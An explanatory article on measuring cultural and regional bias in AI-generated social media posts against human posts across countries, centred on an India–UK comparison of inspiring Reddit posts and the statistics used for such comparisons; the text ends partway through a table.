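# Cultural and regional bias in AI-written social media posts compared with human posts across countries

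## What is being compared, and why it matters

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can write social media posts in the style of a person from a particular country. To study cultural and regional bias in these posts, researchers compare them with posts by people in that country. The human posts are the baseline, and any consistent difference from them counts as bias, whether or not it would offend a reader.

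In *Cross-cultural Inspiration Detection and Analysis in Real and LLM-generated Social Media Data*, Ignat, Lakshmy and Mihalcea (2024) gathered Reddit posts about what inspires people in India and the UK, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write others for comparison. For example, one human post from India is about Baji Rout, a 12-year-old boy whom British police shot dead after he refused to take them across a river. One of GPT-4's posts for India praises A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the rocket scientist who became president, for his humble beginnings and his devotion to the country, and ends with a resolution to "work harder, dream big, and contribute to society".

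Both posts are patriotic and honour a real Indian. The first only recounts an event, while the second lists virtues and draws a lesson. One pair cannot establish a pattern, since another might show the opposite. Even if the contrast held over thousands of posts, it could have two explanations. GPT-4 may add an uplifting lesson whichever country it writes for, as part of a general machine style. Or the contrast may vary by country, for instance if GPT-4 picks famous statesmen for India but not for Britain. Only a comparison of at least two countries can reveal such a country-specific gap.

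### How a model writes as someone from somewhere

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developers train it to do this on a vast body of text, most of it from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. To produce a post, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Patterns that are common in the training text therefore tend to be common in the output, as Barolo notes, and rare ones stay rare. If the web holds far more tributes to Kalam than to Baji Rout, a request for an Indian inspiration will more often produce a post about Kalam.

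A model with only this training is a base model. Given the opening of a Reddit thread, it continues the thread. Developers then use post-training, a later round of training on example answers and human preferences, to turn the base model into an assistant that responds to requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as posts from one city. It matters which stage a bias comes from. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), summarising earlier tests, reports that model answers vary less than human answers, and that the gap is widest in models trained to follow instructions. Some of this sameness may therefore come from post-training rather than from the web.

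Most users write a persona prompt, an instruction to write as a certain kind of person, rather than training the model. One prompt that Ignat and colleagues used was "Imagine you're a person from {location} and use Reddit regularly", with the country filled in. The prompt adds words to the text that the model continues, which shifts the probabilities of its next words but leaves the model itself unchanged.

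Persona prompts have a known weakness. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang and Morgenstern (2024) argue that these prompts tend to bring out what others think of a group, because web text is rarely labeled with its author's identity and text that names a group may well come from an outsider. They support this with data from 3,200 participants and four models. Their reasoning extends easily to nationalities, but their measurements cover only 16 identities, all of them groups within the United States.

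### Three ways to get a place wrong

A post can be wrong for a place in its themes (what it is about), the values it expresses (what it treats as good, or as owed to others) or its vocabulary, which includes names, slang and spelling. It can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, a generated post about going home to Kerala for the harvest festival of Onam has a suitable theme, but it may misjudge local values if it advises readers to put their careers before their parents, and its vocabulary is off if it calls the festival "the holidays".

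Local words are probably the easiest of the three for a model to supply. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) had six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3, write children's stories and explanations for 193 nationalities. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children featured Raj, temples and peacocks, and those for British children featured Oliver and London. But the similarity between countries' texts correlated only weakly with the similarity of their values, as measured by surveys. Bhatt and Diaz measured text similarity by word overlap, so they could have missed similar values expressed in different words. They also had no human stories for comparison, so we don't know how strong the correlation should be.

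### Flattening, exaggeration and reversal

When researchers compare several countries, the differences between countries become a result in their own right. Suppose that 30 in every 100 human posts from India about a good weekend mention family, against 20 in every 100 from Britain. A model can distort that difference in three ways:

- Flattening: the model's posts mention family 26 times in 100 for India and 25 for Britain, so the countries look more alike than they are.
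- Exaggeration: the figures are 60 and 10, a real difference blown up into a stereotype.
- Reversal: the figures are 15 and 35, and the difference runs the wrong way.

A model that gave 50 and 40 would make none of these errors, because it keeps the ten-point difference. It would still mention family too often in everyone's posts, which is again general machine style.

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) use survey answers to measure the first two errors. For each question, they measure how far each country's distribution of answers is from the average across all countries. They average these distances over countries and questions, then divide the model's figure by the human one. A result of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do. Across four openly available models, personas that gave only the country heavily exaggerated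 the differences, scoring 184% to 501%. Long personas with beliefs, personality and lifestyle understated them, scoring 14% to 59%.

The same model can therefore exaggerate or flatten differences between countries, depending on the prompt. The experiment's design probably accounts for part of both results. All 300 simulated respondents from a country shared the same one-line persona, so their answers may have clustered, which would make countries look further apart on this measure. The details in the long personas came from a list that was not tailored to the country, which makes countries look more alike, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also cannot detect reversals, because the score can stay the same when two countries trade places.

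It is not always easy to tell from a reported gap which type of error a model has made. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual does). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training text, which may be right, but flattening could explain much of the pattern without any stereotype. Nigeria has the lowest survey score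 of the ten countries and Japan the highest, so advice that stayed near one middle value for everyone would also be too individualist for Nigeria and too collectivist for Japan.

Models can flatten differences between countries even when their answers agree more closely with those of real people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Every model's agreement with real respondents rose, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. But the average disagreement between personas from different countries fell from at least 17.5 points to below 11, compared with 37.9 for real people. The fine-tuned models had drifted towards the most popular answer, which is a safe guess for any individual but doesn't show how the countries differ.

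### Why survey answers are weaker evidence

Most of the figures on flattening come from questionnaires, as does most research on the values of language models. Questionnaires are convenient because the World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family and authority since 1981, so researchers already have a human baseline for dozens of countries and need only put the same questions to a model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies of this general kind, and in 22 of them the model picks an option or gives a score instead of writing freely. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies the survey approach to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, using 101 questions in thirteen countries.

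However, the answers change easily with the test setup. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models from 2024 and early 2025, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Libovický found that the method of picking tokens also affects the answers. Under one setting, a small Mistral model's answers were about as close to those of Americans as one Western country's are to another's, but under a different setting they were further from American answers than German answers are from Iranian ones.

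Even stable questionnaire answers may reveal little about what a model writes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open models. They ranked ten values for each model twice, first from its questionnaire answers and then from the probability it assigned to ready-made replies to everyday requests. Earlier work with human raters had linked these replies to particular values. Rankings from two versions of the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.74, but the questionnaire and reply rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3.

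Song and colleagues explain that a questionnaire item makes its purpose obvious. When they asked the models to identify which value or trait an item measured, accuracy was high for the questionnaires (0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and close to zero for the everyday replies (0.09). A model can therefore fit its answer to what a questionnaire item measures, but an ordinary request lacks that cue.

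Persona prompts showed the same split. Telling a model to be old, young, left-wing or right-wing moved its questionnaire answers broadly the way real groups differ, but the changes in how it scored fixed replies were unrelated to those differences. This is the most worrying result in the survey literature for anyone who generates posts with persona prompts. However, the personas were demographic, not national, and the models did not write their own replies.

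People also don't always act on the values they profess. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between people's stated values and their choices in described situations, compared with 0.3 for models. For models, the mismatch may also vary by country. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they selected across twelve countries. GPT-4o-mini, the most consistent model overall, scored 0.67 out of 1 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

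Surveys also do not measure what people post. Someone who tells an interviewer that religion is very important may write online only about cricket, and a model that filled that person's posts with prayer would match the survey but misrepresent the posts. A matched comparison avoids this problem by comparing generated text for a place with human text from the same place on the same topic.

### Who relies on such text, and how well it represents people

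Researchers are the best-documented users. Some replace survey respondents with simulated ones, and others fill an artificial social network with model-written accounts to study how opinions or quarrels spread. If the model flattens differences between countries, such a network will show agreement where countries actually disagree. People who ask an assistant to draft or polish a post depend on the same model defaults, and they publish the result under their own names. Operators of fake accounts can also use posts that pass as local.

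Researchers disagree about whether models represent populations well enough for research. Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Margins*, reviewed 211 papers that appeared before December 2024. Of these, 29% concluded that models are representative of the people under study, 34% that they are partly representative and 32% that they are not. The remaining 5% reached no conclusion. The conclusions depended a good deal on which people the papers studied.

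| Population under study | Papers | Share with a positive conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| Other named populations | 39 | 23% |
| United States, implied | 34 | 14% |
| Global | 9 | 11% |

Papers that did not specify a population were thus the most likely to be optimistic. Only nine papers attempted to cover a global population, so the 11% figure for that group represents a single paper. Positive papers were also more likely to omit a breakdown by demographic group (30%, compared with 10% of negative papers).

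The 29% figure probably makes the models that most people use look better than they are. Sen and colleagues counted a paper as positive if it reported success in removing a bias, so the figure covers models modified to reduce bias as well as unmodified ones. Among papers that relied on persona prompts, 24% were positive, compared with 63% of those that used fine-tuning. Many of the positive papers relied on multiple-choice and other closed answers, the format least like a social media post. All of the papers predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so the review is a better guide to the field's research practices than to what current models can do.

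## How the gap is measured

In a matched comparison, researchers choose a place online to represent a country, collect what people wrote there, have a model write the same kind of text, and compare the two sets. Choices at each step can create a false gap or hide a real one.

### From forum to comparison

Posts rarely state their author's nationality, so researchers use the forum where a post appeared as a substitute. For India, Ignat and colleagues used r/india, a general forum ("subreddit") on Reddit, and subreddits for states such as Kerala and cities such as Chennai. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) studied 18 countries using questions from Yahoo! Answers, a question site that closed in 2021.

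The human posts should share a topic. Ignat and colleagues searched for words such as "inspiration" and "motivation", then picked out the inspiring posts with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts. They acknowledge that a keyword search misses inspiring posts that don't use such words.

Researchers next give the model a task comparable to the one people did. Ignat and colleagues showed GPT-4 one real inspiring post and asked for another of at most 100 tokens. Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, matched the tasks more closely. They took 100 posts for each of 35 personas, including people from Canada, Mumbai and Singapore, and collected ten human comments on each post. They then had three models comment on the same posts, so differences in subject cannot explain any differences in the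 comments.

### Counting words and topics

The simplest way to compare the two sets of posts is to count words. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a dictionary that sorts words into categories, and a text's score for a category is the percentage of its words in that category. A word can belong to several categories. In the 2015 version, which Ignat and colleagues used, "mother" adds to the scores for family, female and social words. The method is easy to check, and the same text always gets the same score.

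However, LIWC ignores context. "My phone doesn't work" adds to the work score just as "I work in Leeds" does. Its makers tested it on long texts, but many posts are short, and in a post of 50 words, one word moves a score by two percentage points. Words missing from the dictionary don't add to any category score, which may affect human posts more than generated ones. If an Indian writer calls her mother "amma", the word probably adds nothing to the family score, while "mother" in a generated post raises it.

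Some researchers combine LIWC categories into scores for broad cultural traits. Borah and colleagues used such scores to test seven expectations from cross-cultural research, such as that Western societies are more individualist than Asian and Latin American ones. Only two of the seven clearly held in the human-written questions. Either the expectations don't hold for people on a question site, or the word counts don't capture the traits.

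LIWC's makers fixed its categories in advance. A topic model instead finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts, such as "salary", "savings" and "pension", and estimates how much of each post belongs to each group. The researcher chooses the number of groups and names them, and both choices affect the result. Malik and colleagues applied a common topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, to features of style rather than to words. They tried six different numbers of groups between 5 and 20, chose eight by inspection, and had ChatGPT give the groups names such as "Cheerful" and "Judgmental".

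A word-association plot places each word according to how often it occurs in each of two sets of posts, so words typical of only one set appear at the edges. Ignat and colleagues made theirs with a program called Scattertext. These plots can suggest what to examine, but they draw attention to extremes. A word can stand out even if only a few posts contain it, and the plot doesn't show whether those posts are praise or complaints.

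To compare interests, researchers can also rank topics from most to least popular and measure how well two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). For n topics without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a topic's positions in the two rankings. Suppose people rank family, music, politics and pets in that order, and the model swaps family and music. Those two topics are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The measure ignores the size of a lead, so the top topic counts as first whether it has half of all posts or barely more than the second.

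Borah and colleagues used rank correlation to compare human and model rankings of 16 topics, but the two rankings came from different tasks. They ranked human interests by the number of questions people asked on each topic, and asked the models to rank the topics by how interesting people in the country find them. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between what people ask about and what they would say they care about.

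The published topic rankings may also contain ties. In all nine countries with more than 300 human questions, the leading topics run in alphabetical order (arts, beauty, business in the UK), which suggests that they had equal counts and were sorted alphabetically. If so, the correlations for those countries are weak evidence about interests.

### Classifying values

Several researchers have trained classifiers to detect the values expressed in a post, because counting words doesn't reveal them. Many use the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite.

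Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, built two classifiers for Reddit posts. The first estimates the probability that a post expresses a given value. If that probability is above one half, the second estimates whether the post is for or against the value. Averaging the scores over many posts gives a profile of the subreddit. Keeping the two scores separate is important because a subreddit can discuss a value and still lean against it, as both r/religion and r/atheism do with tradition.

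The classifiers were trained mainly on arguments and short scenarios, so Borenstein and colleagues checked them on Reddit text. Three people ranked posts by how closely they related to a value, and their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 on average. The classifier's rankings correlated with the combined human rankings at 0.51.

Borenstein and colleagues then compared the Reddit scores with survey results. Within the United States, the two agreed fairly well. Subreddits for more religious states discussed tradition more (a correlation of 0.63), as did those for more conservative states (0.55). But across 32 countries and all ten values, the average correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. They suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents and that online discussion is more reactive. Translation may also have contributed, because they used Google Translate for non-English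 posts, while the subreddits for US states needed no translation.

Readers often disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated posts from X for 19 values, a more detailed version of Schwartz's list. The average rank correlation between two readers of the same post was only 0.201. GPT-4o's correlation with readers was slightly lower, at 0.165, but rose to 0.294 after fine-tuning on posts that readers mostly agreed about.

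The correlations make the disagreement look larger than it is. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two readers each see one value in a post, but each sees a different value, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree about the other 17. If neither sees any value, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, so Epstein and colleagues had to leave such cases out.

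Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between readers, though. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Readers from different countries might disagree even more, and a classifier trained on American judgements would label everyone's posts as American readers would.

Classifiers also make some mistakes far more often than others. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models agreed with the reference label 68% of the time, and two human annotators chose the same value for 62% of the texts. In about half of their errors, the models chose a neighbouring value, and they often confused two values mainly in one direction. For example, they labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9%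 of benevolence texts as universalism.

A classifier that confuses posts about the fate of humanity with posts about relatives would make two countries look more alike than they are if people in one wrote about humanity and people in the other wrote about their relatives. Comparing human posts with generated ones is fair only if the classifier makes this mistake equally often in both.

### Comparing whole profiles

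Many of these tools produce a profile, a set of shares that add up to 100%. Malik and colleagues reduced the difference between two profiles to one number with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of category i in the human text, Q(i) is its share in the generated text, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all categories. Identical profiles score 0, and there is no upper limit.

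In the invented example below, three models imitate human comments that are mostly cheerful or critical, with a few questions.

| Comments by | Cheerful | Critical | Questions | Comments in 100 that fall in the wrong category | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 35% | 5% | – | – |
| Model A | 50% | 45% | 5% | 10 | 0.021 |
| Model B | 60% | 39% | 1% | 4 | 0.043 |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | 0% | 5 | 0.955 |

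Model A puts twice as many comments in the wrong category as model C, but model C's score is about 45 times as high because it has no comments in the questions category. The formula divides by Q(i), so a share of zero would make the result infinite, and researchers usually replace the zero with a tiny number. With one in ten billion, the questions category alone adds 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.0000000001), or about 1.00, to model C's score. With one in a million, model C's total would fall to 0.49, although its comments would be the same.

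The same thing happens with real data. Malik and colleagues also add a small number, and their scores are consistent with a value of one in ten billion. GPT-3.5's comments for Canada scored 1.75, of which about 1.40 came from a single style, "Direct", which made up 7% of the human profile and none of the model's. A very high divergence can therefore arise just because a model never uses a style that people seldom use. The score also cannot show whether a model is too cheerful or not cheerful enough.

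### Telling human from machine

Researchers can also train a classifier to separate generated posts from human ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing is right half the time, so accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested replies by nine openly available models on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Before the researchers tried to make the replies more human, accuracy never fell below 85%.

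High accuracy in telling AI posts from human ones shows that they differ, but the difference may not be cultural. On X, for example, the numbers of hashtags and emoji were strong clues. Low accuracy doesn't mean that the posts have similar topics and emotions. Llama 3.1 8B was among the harder models to detect, but also among those that differed from people on the most topics and emotions.

The result also depends heavily on which model wrote the posts. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), one detection score fell from 0.92 for GPT-4o to 0.53 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o (0.5 is chance). *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned models came closest to human replies.

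Human judges can replace the classifier. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people a real Reddit conversation beside a generated one and asked which was human. But people miss differences that software detects. Ignat and colleagues found GPT-4's posts hard to tell from real ones by eye, while their classifiers told them apart accurately.

### Testing for a country-specific gap

None of these tools can show by itself whether a difference depends on the country. For that, take any score, such as the share of posts that mention family, and call it H in human posts and G in generated posts. For countries a and b, the country-specific gap is:

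(G_a − G_b) − (H_a − H_b)

The gap is the difference between the two countries in generated posts minus the difference between them in human posts. It equals (G_a − H_a) − (G_b − H_b), where G and H are the values for generated and human posts in countries a and b. This is the model's error for one country minus its error for the other. An error of the same size in both countries cancels out, so the test removes general machine style.

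In the earlier example of posts about a good weekend, 30 in 100 human posts from India mention family, compared with 20 in 100 from Britain, a difference of +10.

| Generated, India | Generated, Britain | Generated difference | Country-specific gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25 | +1 | −9 | Flattening |
| 60 | 10 | +50 | +40 | Exaggeration |
| 15 | 35 | −20 | −30 | Reversal |
| 50 | 40 | +10 | 0 | General machine style only |

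The gap is negative for both flattening and reversal, so the sign of the generated difference has to tell them apart.

Whether AI appears to exaggerate or flatten the gap between countries can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the posts that Ignat and colleagues studied, religious words made up 0.4% of human text for India and 0.1% for the UK, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% of GPT-4's text. The gap is wider in GPT-4's text when measured as a difference (0.5 percentage points, up from 0.3) but narrower when measured as a ratio (less than two, down from about four).

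The test needs many posts because it combines four estimates, each with sampling error. If about a quarter of posts mention family, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points with 100 posts in each of the four sets, and about 5 points with 1,000 in each. Borah and colleagues had between 52 and 570 human questions per country, so only very large gaps would be reliable for the countries with the fewest questions.

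When a study covers dozens of countries, two numbers can replace the many pairwise comparisons. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which people in 90 societies rated the acceptability of 150 everyday behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in a particular situation. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated each society's average rating.

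The spread of the models' estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of the real spread, so the models flattened the differences between societies. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, as the correlation between estimated and real ratings averaged 0.23 to 0.33. Unlike the score that Chae and colleagues used, the correlation can also show a reversal, in which case it would be negative. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports such reversals in survey simulations, where a model ranked European countries backwards on some questions.

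Comparing country averages misses variation within each country. Model answers vary less than human ones, so a model could match a country's average and still make everyone there sound the same.

### Threats to validity

The users of a national subreddit don't represent the country's whole population. Malik and colleagues describe Reddit users as often younger, more comfortable with technology and mainly English-speaking. National subreddits also attract tourists and other outsiders, and Borenstein and colleagues excluded those that outsiders dominate. Only 32 of the 49 countries in their survey data had enough usable posts, so countries with little discussion on Reddit were left out. If a model writes like an average Indian, its posts will differ from those on r/india, and the difference will look like an error. Asking the model to write as an Indian who uses Reddit, as Ignat and colleagues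 did, reduces the mismatch.

English-only studies leave out much of what people post in countries such as Brazil. Machine translation lets studies include those posts, but it can lose slang and wordplay, and it can itself create a country-specific gap. Borah and colleagues used Google Translate for Spanish questions from Argentina, while the British questions and the models' questions for both countries needed no translation. Any extra gap for Argentina could therefore come partly from the translation.

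Human posts are often older than the model. GPT-5, which Borah and colleagues tested, appeared four years after Yahoo! Answers closed, so some differences may reflect the passage of time. Old posts may also be in the model's training data. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned their personas from similar texts, which would make generated posts look more lifelike than they would on a new topic. Posts newer than the training data avoid this problem, but they may discuss events the model cannot know about. A result that holds for both old and new posts is therefore more convincing than one from either alone.

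Filtering the human posts also changes the baseline. Ignat and colleagues removed toxic posts, hate speech and profanity, but Pagan and colleagues found that toxicity was among the best clues for separating human from generated replies on all three platforms. Deleting rude posts therefore probably makes the gap look smaller. If people swear more in one country than in another, or if the filter misreads local slang, the distortion will also differ by country. Filtering for clarity carries a similar risk. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove posts that most raters would struggle to understand. This filter kept 63% of the posts and was probably more likely to remove those full of local references.

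Finally, researchers often tell models to draw on a culture, though the human writers were never told to. Borah and colleagues told models to write questions "based on your cultural context". On the topic of society and culture, Llama 3 8B, writing as a French person, asked about the role of public holidays in French society. On the same topic, a person in Singapore, who had not been told to represent the country, had asked whether the coronavirus or climate change was more dangerous.

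Even naming the country in the prompt can change what a model writes. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 write short stories in several languages, with and without a line such as "I live in Turkey". With the line, each model's stories became more alike, although the change for GPT-4o was within the margin of error. A model acting as judge also rated the stories written with the line as more stereotyped. A fairer prompt gives the model the same material the human writers saw. Malik and colleagues partly did this by reusing the original Reddit posts, but they still asked for ten comments at once, in the language style of a person from a named place.

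## Inspiring posts from India and the UK

*InspAIred* (Ignat, Lakshmy and Mihalcea, 2025), the source of the tributes to Baji Rout and Abdul Kalam, is the most direct comparison of human and generated posts between two countries. It compares 2,000 inspiring Reddit posts by people with 2,000 written by GPT-4, half for India and half for the UK. It also includes 2,000 human posts that are not inspiring, which can serve as a second baseline. This is the published version of a 2024 paper and appeared in the proceedings of *The 3rd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP*. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer model.

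### Building the dataset

Ignat and colleagues scraped about 5,300 posts and comments using the keyword search described above. For India, they focused on Kerala, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, so the human baseline leans towards the south and west. For the UK, they used r/UnitedKingdom and regional forums such as r/London.

The classifier that picked out the inspiring posts was trained on about 12,000 Reddit posts from *Detecting Inspiring Content on Social Media* (2021), an earlier study led by Ignat. Those posts were not collected for any particular country, and lay readers rather than experts had judged which were inspiring. Three people from India and three from the UK then each labelled 200 posts from their own country, using a definition of inspiration that included rousing feelings, new thoughts and a motivation to act.

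The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for the UK and 0.29 for India. If they called half of the posts inspiring, two annotators would agree on about 62% of posts in the UK and 65% in India, compared with 50% by chance. Ignat and colleagues counted a post as inspiring if at least one of the three annotators did. The classifier matched the resulting labels for about 73% of posts in each country. After further training on these local labels, it labelled the rest of the dataset. Of the 1,000 inspiring posts for each country, 100 have human labels and 900 have only the classifier's.

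Each request to GPT-4 began with a persona prompt in one of five wordings, followed by a sample exchange in which a user asked for a post about "what inspires you" and received a real one from the dataset. The user then asked again, and GPT-4's reply became the generated post. The real examples were posts that most annotators had found inspiring, so there were at most 200 of them for 2,000 generated posts. Each example must therefore have been used at least ten times on average, which may have made the generated posts more alike. The examples should also have made GPT-4's posts more like human ones, so a persona prompt alone might well produce larger differences.

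Ignat and colleagues checked a sample of the posts for errors. One of the three is from India, and all of them know the UK well enough to recognise its cultural references. They judged 98% of the sampled posts correct apart from typos, which only the human posts contained. GPT-4 therefore seldom got facts about India or Britain wrong, but its posts differed from the human ones in what they were about and how they were written.

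### National achievements and everyday life

To compare themes, Ignat and colleagues grouped words into topics and plotted which topics were most typical of each source.

| Country | Typical of GPT-4's posts | Typical of human posts |
|---|---|---|
| India | Dedication and motivation; the national space agency and its Mars mission | Housing, summer and daily living; films and stardom |
| UK | Health service staff as pandemic heroes; resilience in adversity | Jobs, salaries and savings; exercise and discipline |

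GPT-4 chose subjects that suited each country, such as India's space agency for Indian posts, but the kind of post it wrote differed less. For both countries it favoured public institutions and shared achievements, while people wrote more about their own lives.

The contrast has exceptions. One of the human British posts praises Helen Sharman, a woman and the country's first astronaut, and one of GPT-4's British posts praises the broadcaster David Attenborough. The plots show which topics distinguish the two sources but not how common each topic is, so it is unclear how many of GPT-4's Indian posts mention space or how many human ones mention housing.

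Some of the contrast probably comes from the study's design. The persona prompt named a country, but many of the human posts came from state and city forums, where housing is an obvious subject. GPT-4 was also answering a direct question about inspiration, while people were mostly discussing something else when they used one of the search words. "Motivation" turns up in conversations about gyms and careers, which may be why exercise stands out in the British posts.

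Timing may matter too. According to the published paper, GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, during the pandemic, when praise for health workers was common. Ignat and colleagues give no dates for the human posts. If many were written later, some of the difference comes from the gap in time rather than from the model.

The national heroes probably appear because the prompt names the country. In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Indian participants wrote as themselves, with no persona, using suggestions from either Sarvam-M, an Indian model, or GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestion of a public figure or food was non-Indian 92% of the time, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Apparently, a model can favour foreign celebrities by default but national icons when the prompt asks for an Indian persona.

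### Style, length and spread

Ignat and colleagues also measured four features of style. The table gives the average for each set of posts, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual posts vary.

| Measure | People, India | People, UK | GPT-4, India | GPT-4, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic writing | −16.7 (18.0) | −17.1 (19.9) | −6.9 (10.0) | −7.0 (11.4) |
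| Adjectives | 8.2 (7.8) | 6.6 (5.9) | 8.9 (3.6) | 9.1 (3.9) |
| Readability | 36.3 (63.1) | 53.2 (52.2) | 12.1 (20.6) | 29.6 (18.0) |
| Length in words | 61.1 (59.8) | 43.9 (49.3) | 66.9 (20.3) | 49.9 (16.8) |

The analytic writing score adds the percentages of articles and prepositions in a text, then subtracts those of pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations. Chatty writing scores low because it uses many words like "I", "just" and "can't". GPT-4's posts scored about ten points higher than human ones for both countries. Scores hardly differed between people in the two countries or between GPT-4's two personas, so the higher scores reflect a general machine style, with no sign of a country-specific gap.

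Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

GPT-4's posts scored about 24 points lower for readability than human posts in both countries. The true difference may be larger, because the formula handles casual punctuation badly. A 60-word post with 1.4 syllables per word scores 73 if it has four sentences, but 27 if it has no full stops. Missing full stops would lower the human average and could also explain why human scores vary so much.

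GPT-4 reproduced the differences in length and readability between Indian and British posts almost exactly. Indian posts were 17.2 words longer than British ones when people wrote them, and 17.0 words longer when GPT-4 did. They were also less readable by 16.9 points in the human posts and 17.5 in the generated ones. If GPT-4 saw Indian examples for India and British ones for the UK, the real posts in the prompt are a likely reason, since a model can easily copy the length and rhythm of an example. GPT-4 did not reproduce the difference in adjectives, whose use was 1.6 points higher for India than for the UK in the human posts but slightly lower in the generated ones.

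Generated posts also varied much less than human ones on every measure. The standard deviation of their length was about a third of the human figure, but this may be partly because the prompt limited GPT-4 to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, while people could write as much as they liked. GPT-4's Indian posts averaged 67 words, which suggests that it often wrote close to the limit.

The limit could not directly narrow the spread of the other scores, but length still affects them. Two adjectives make up 20% of a ten-word comment and 3% of a 67-word post, so a set with many very short posts will have more extreme percentages. GPT-4 seldom wrote anything that short. Comparing human posts only with generated posts of similar length would show how much of the sameness is not due to length. Posts that are similar in style can still differ in subject. On X, *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*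 found generated posts more varied in topic than human ones.

### Which differences depend on the country

Ignat and colleagues published average LIWC scores for each country and source, but did not calculate the differences between countries. The table below shows these differences for seven categories, as India's score minus the UK's. Scores are percentages of words.

| Category | People: India, UK | GPT-4: India, UK | Human difference | GPT-4 difference | Gap | Reading |
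|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | Flattening |
| Religion | 0.4, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | Exaggeration |
| Achievement | 1.9, 2.4 | 3.5, 2.6 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | Reversal |
| Work | 3.0, 3.9 | 3.0, 1.9 | −0.9 | +1.1 | +2.0 | Reversal |
| Money | 0.7, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | Reversal |
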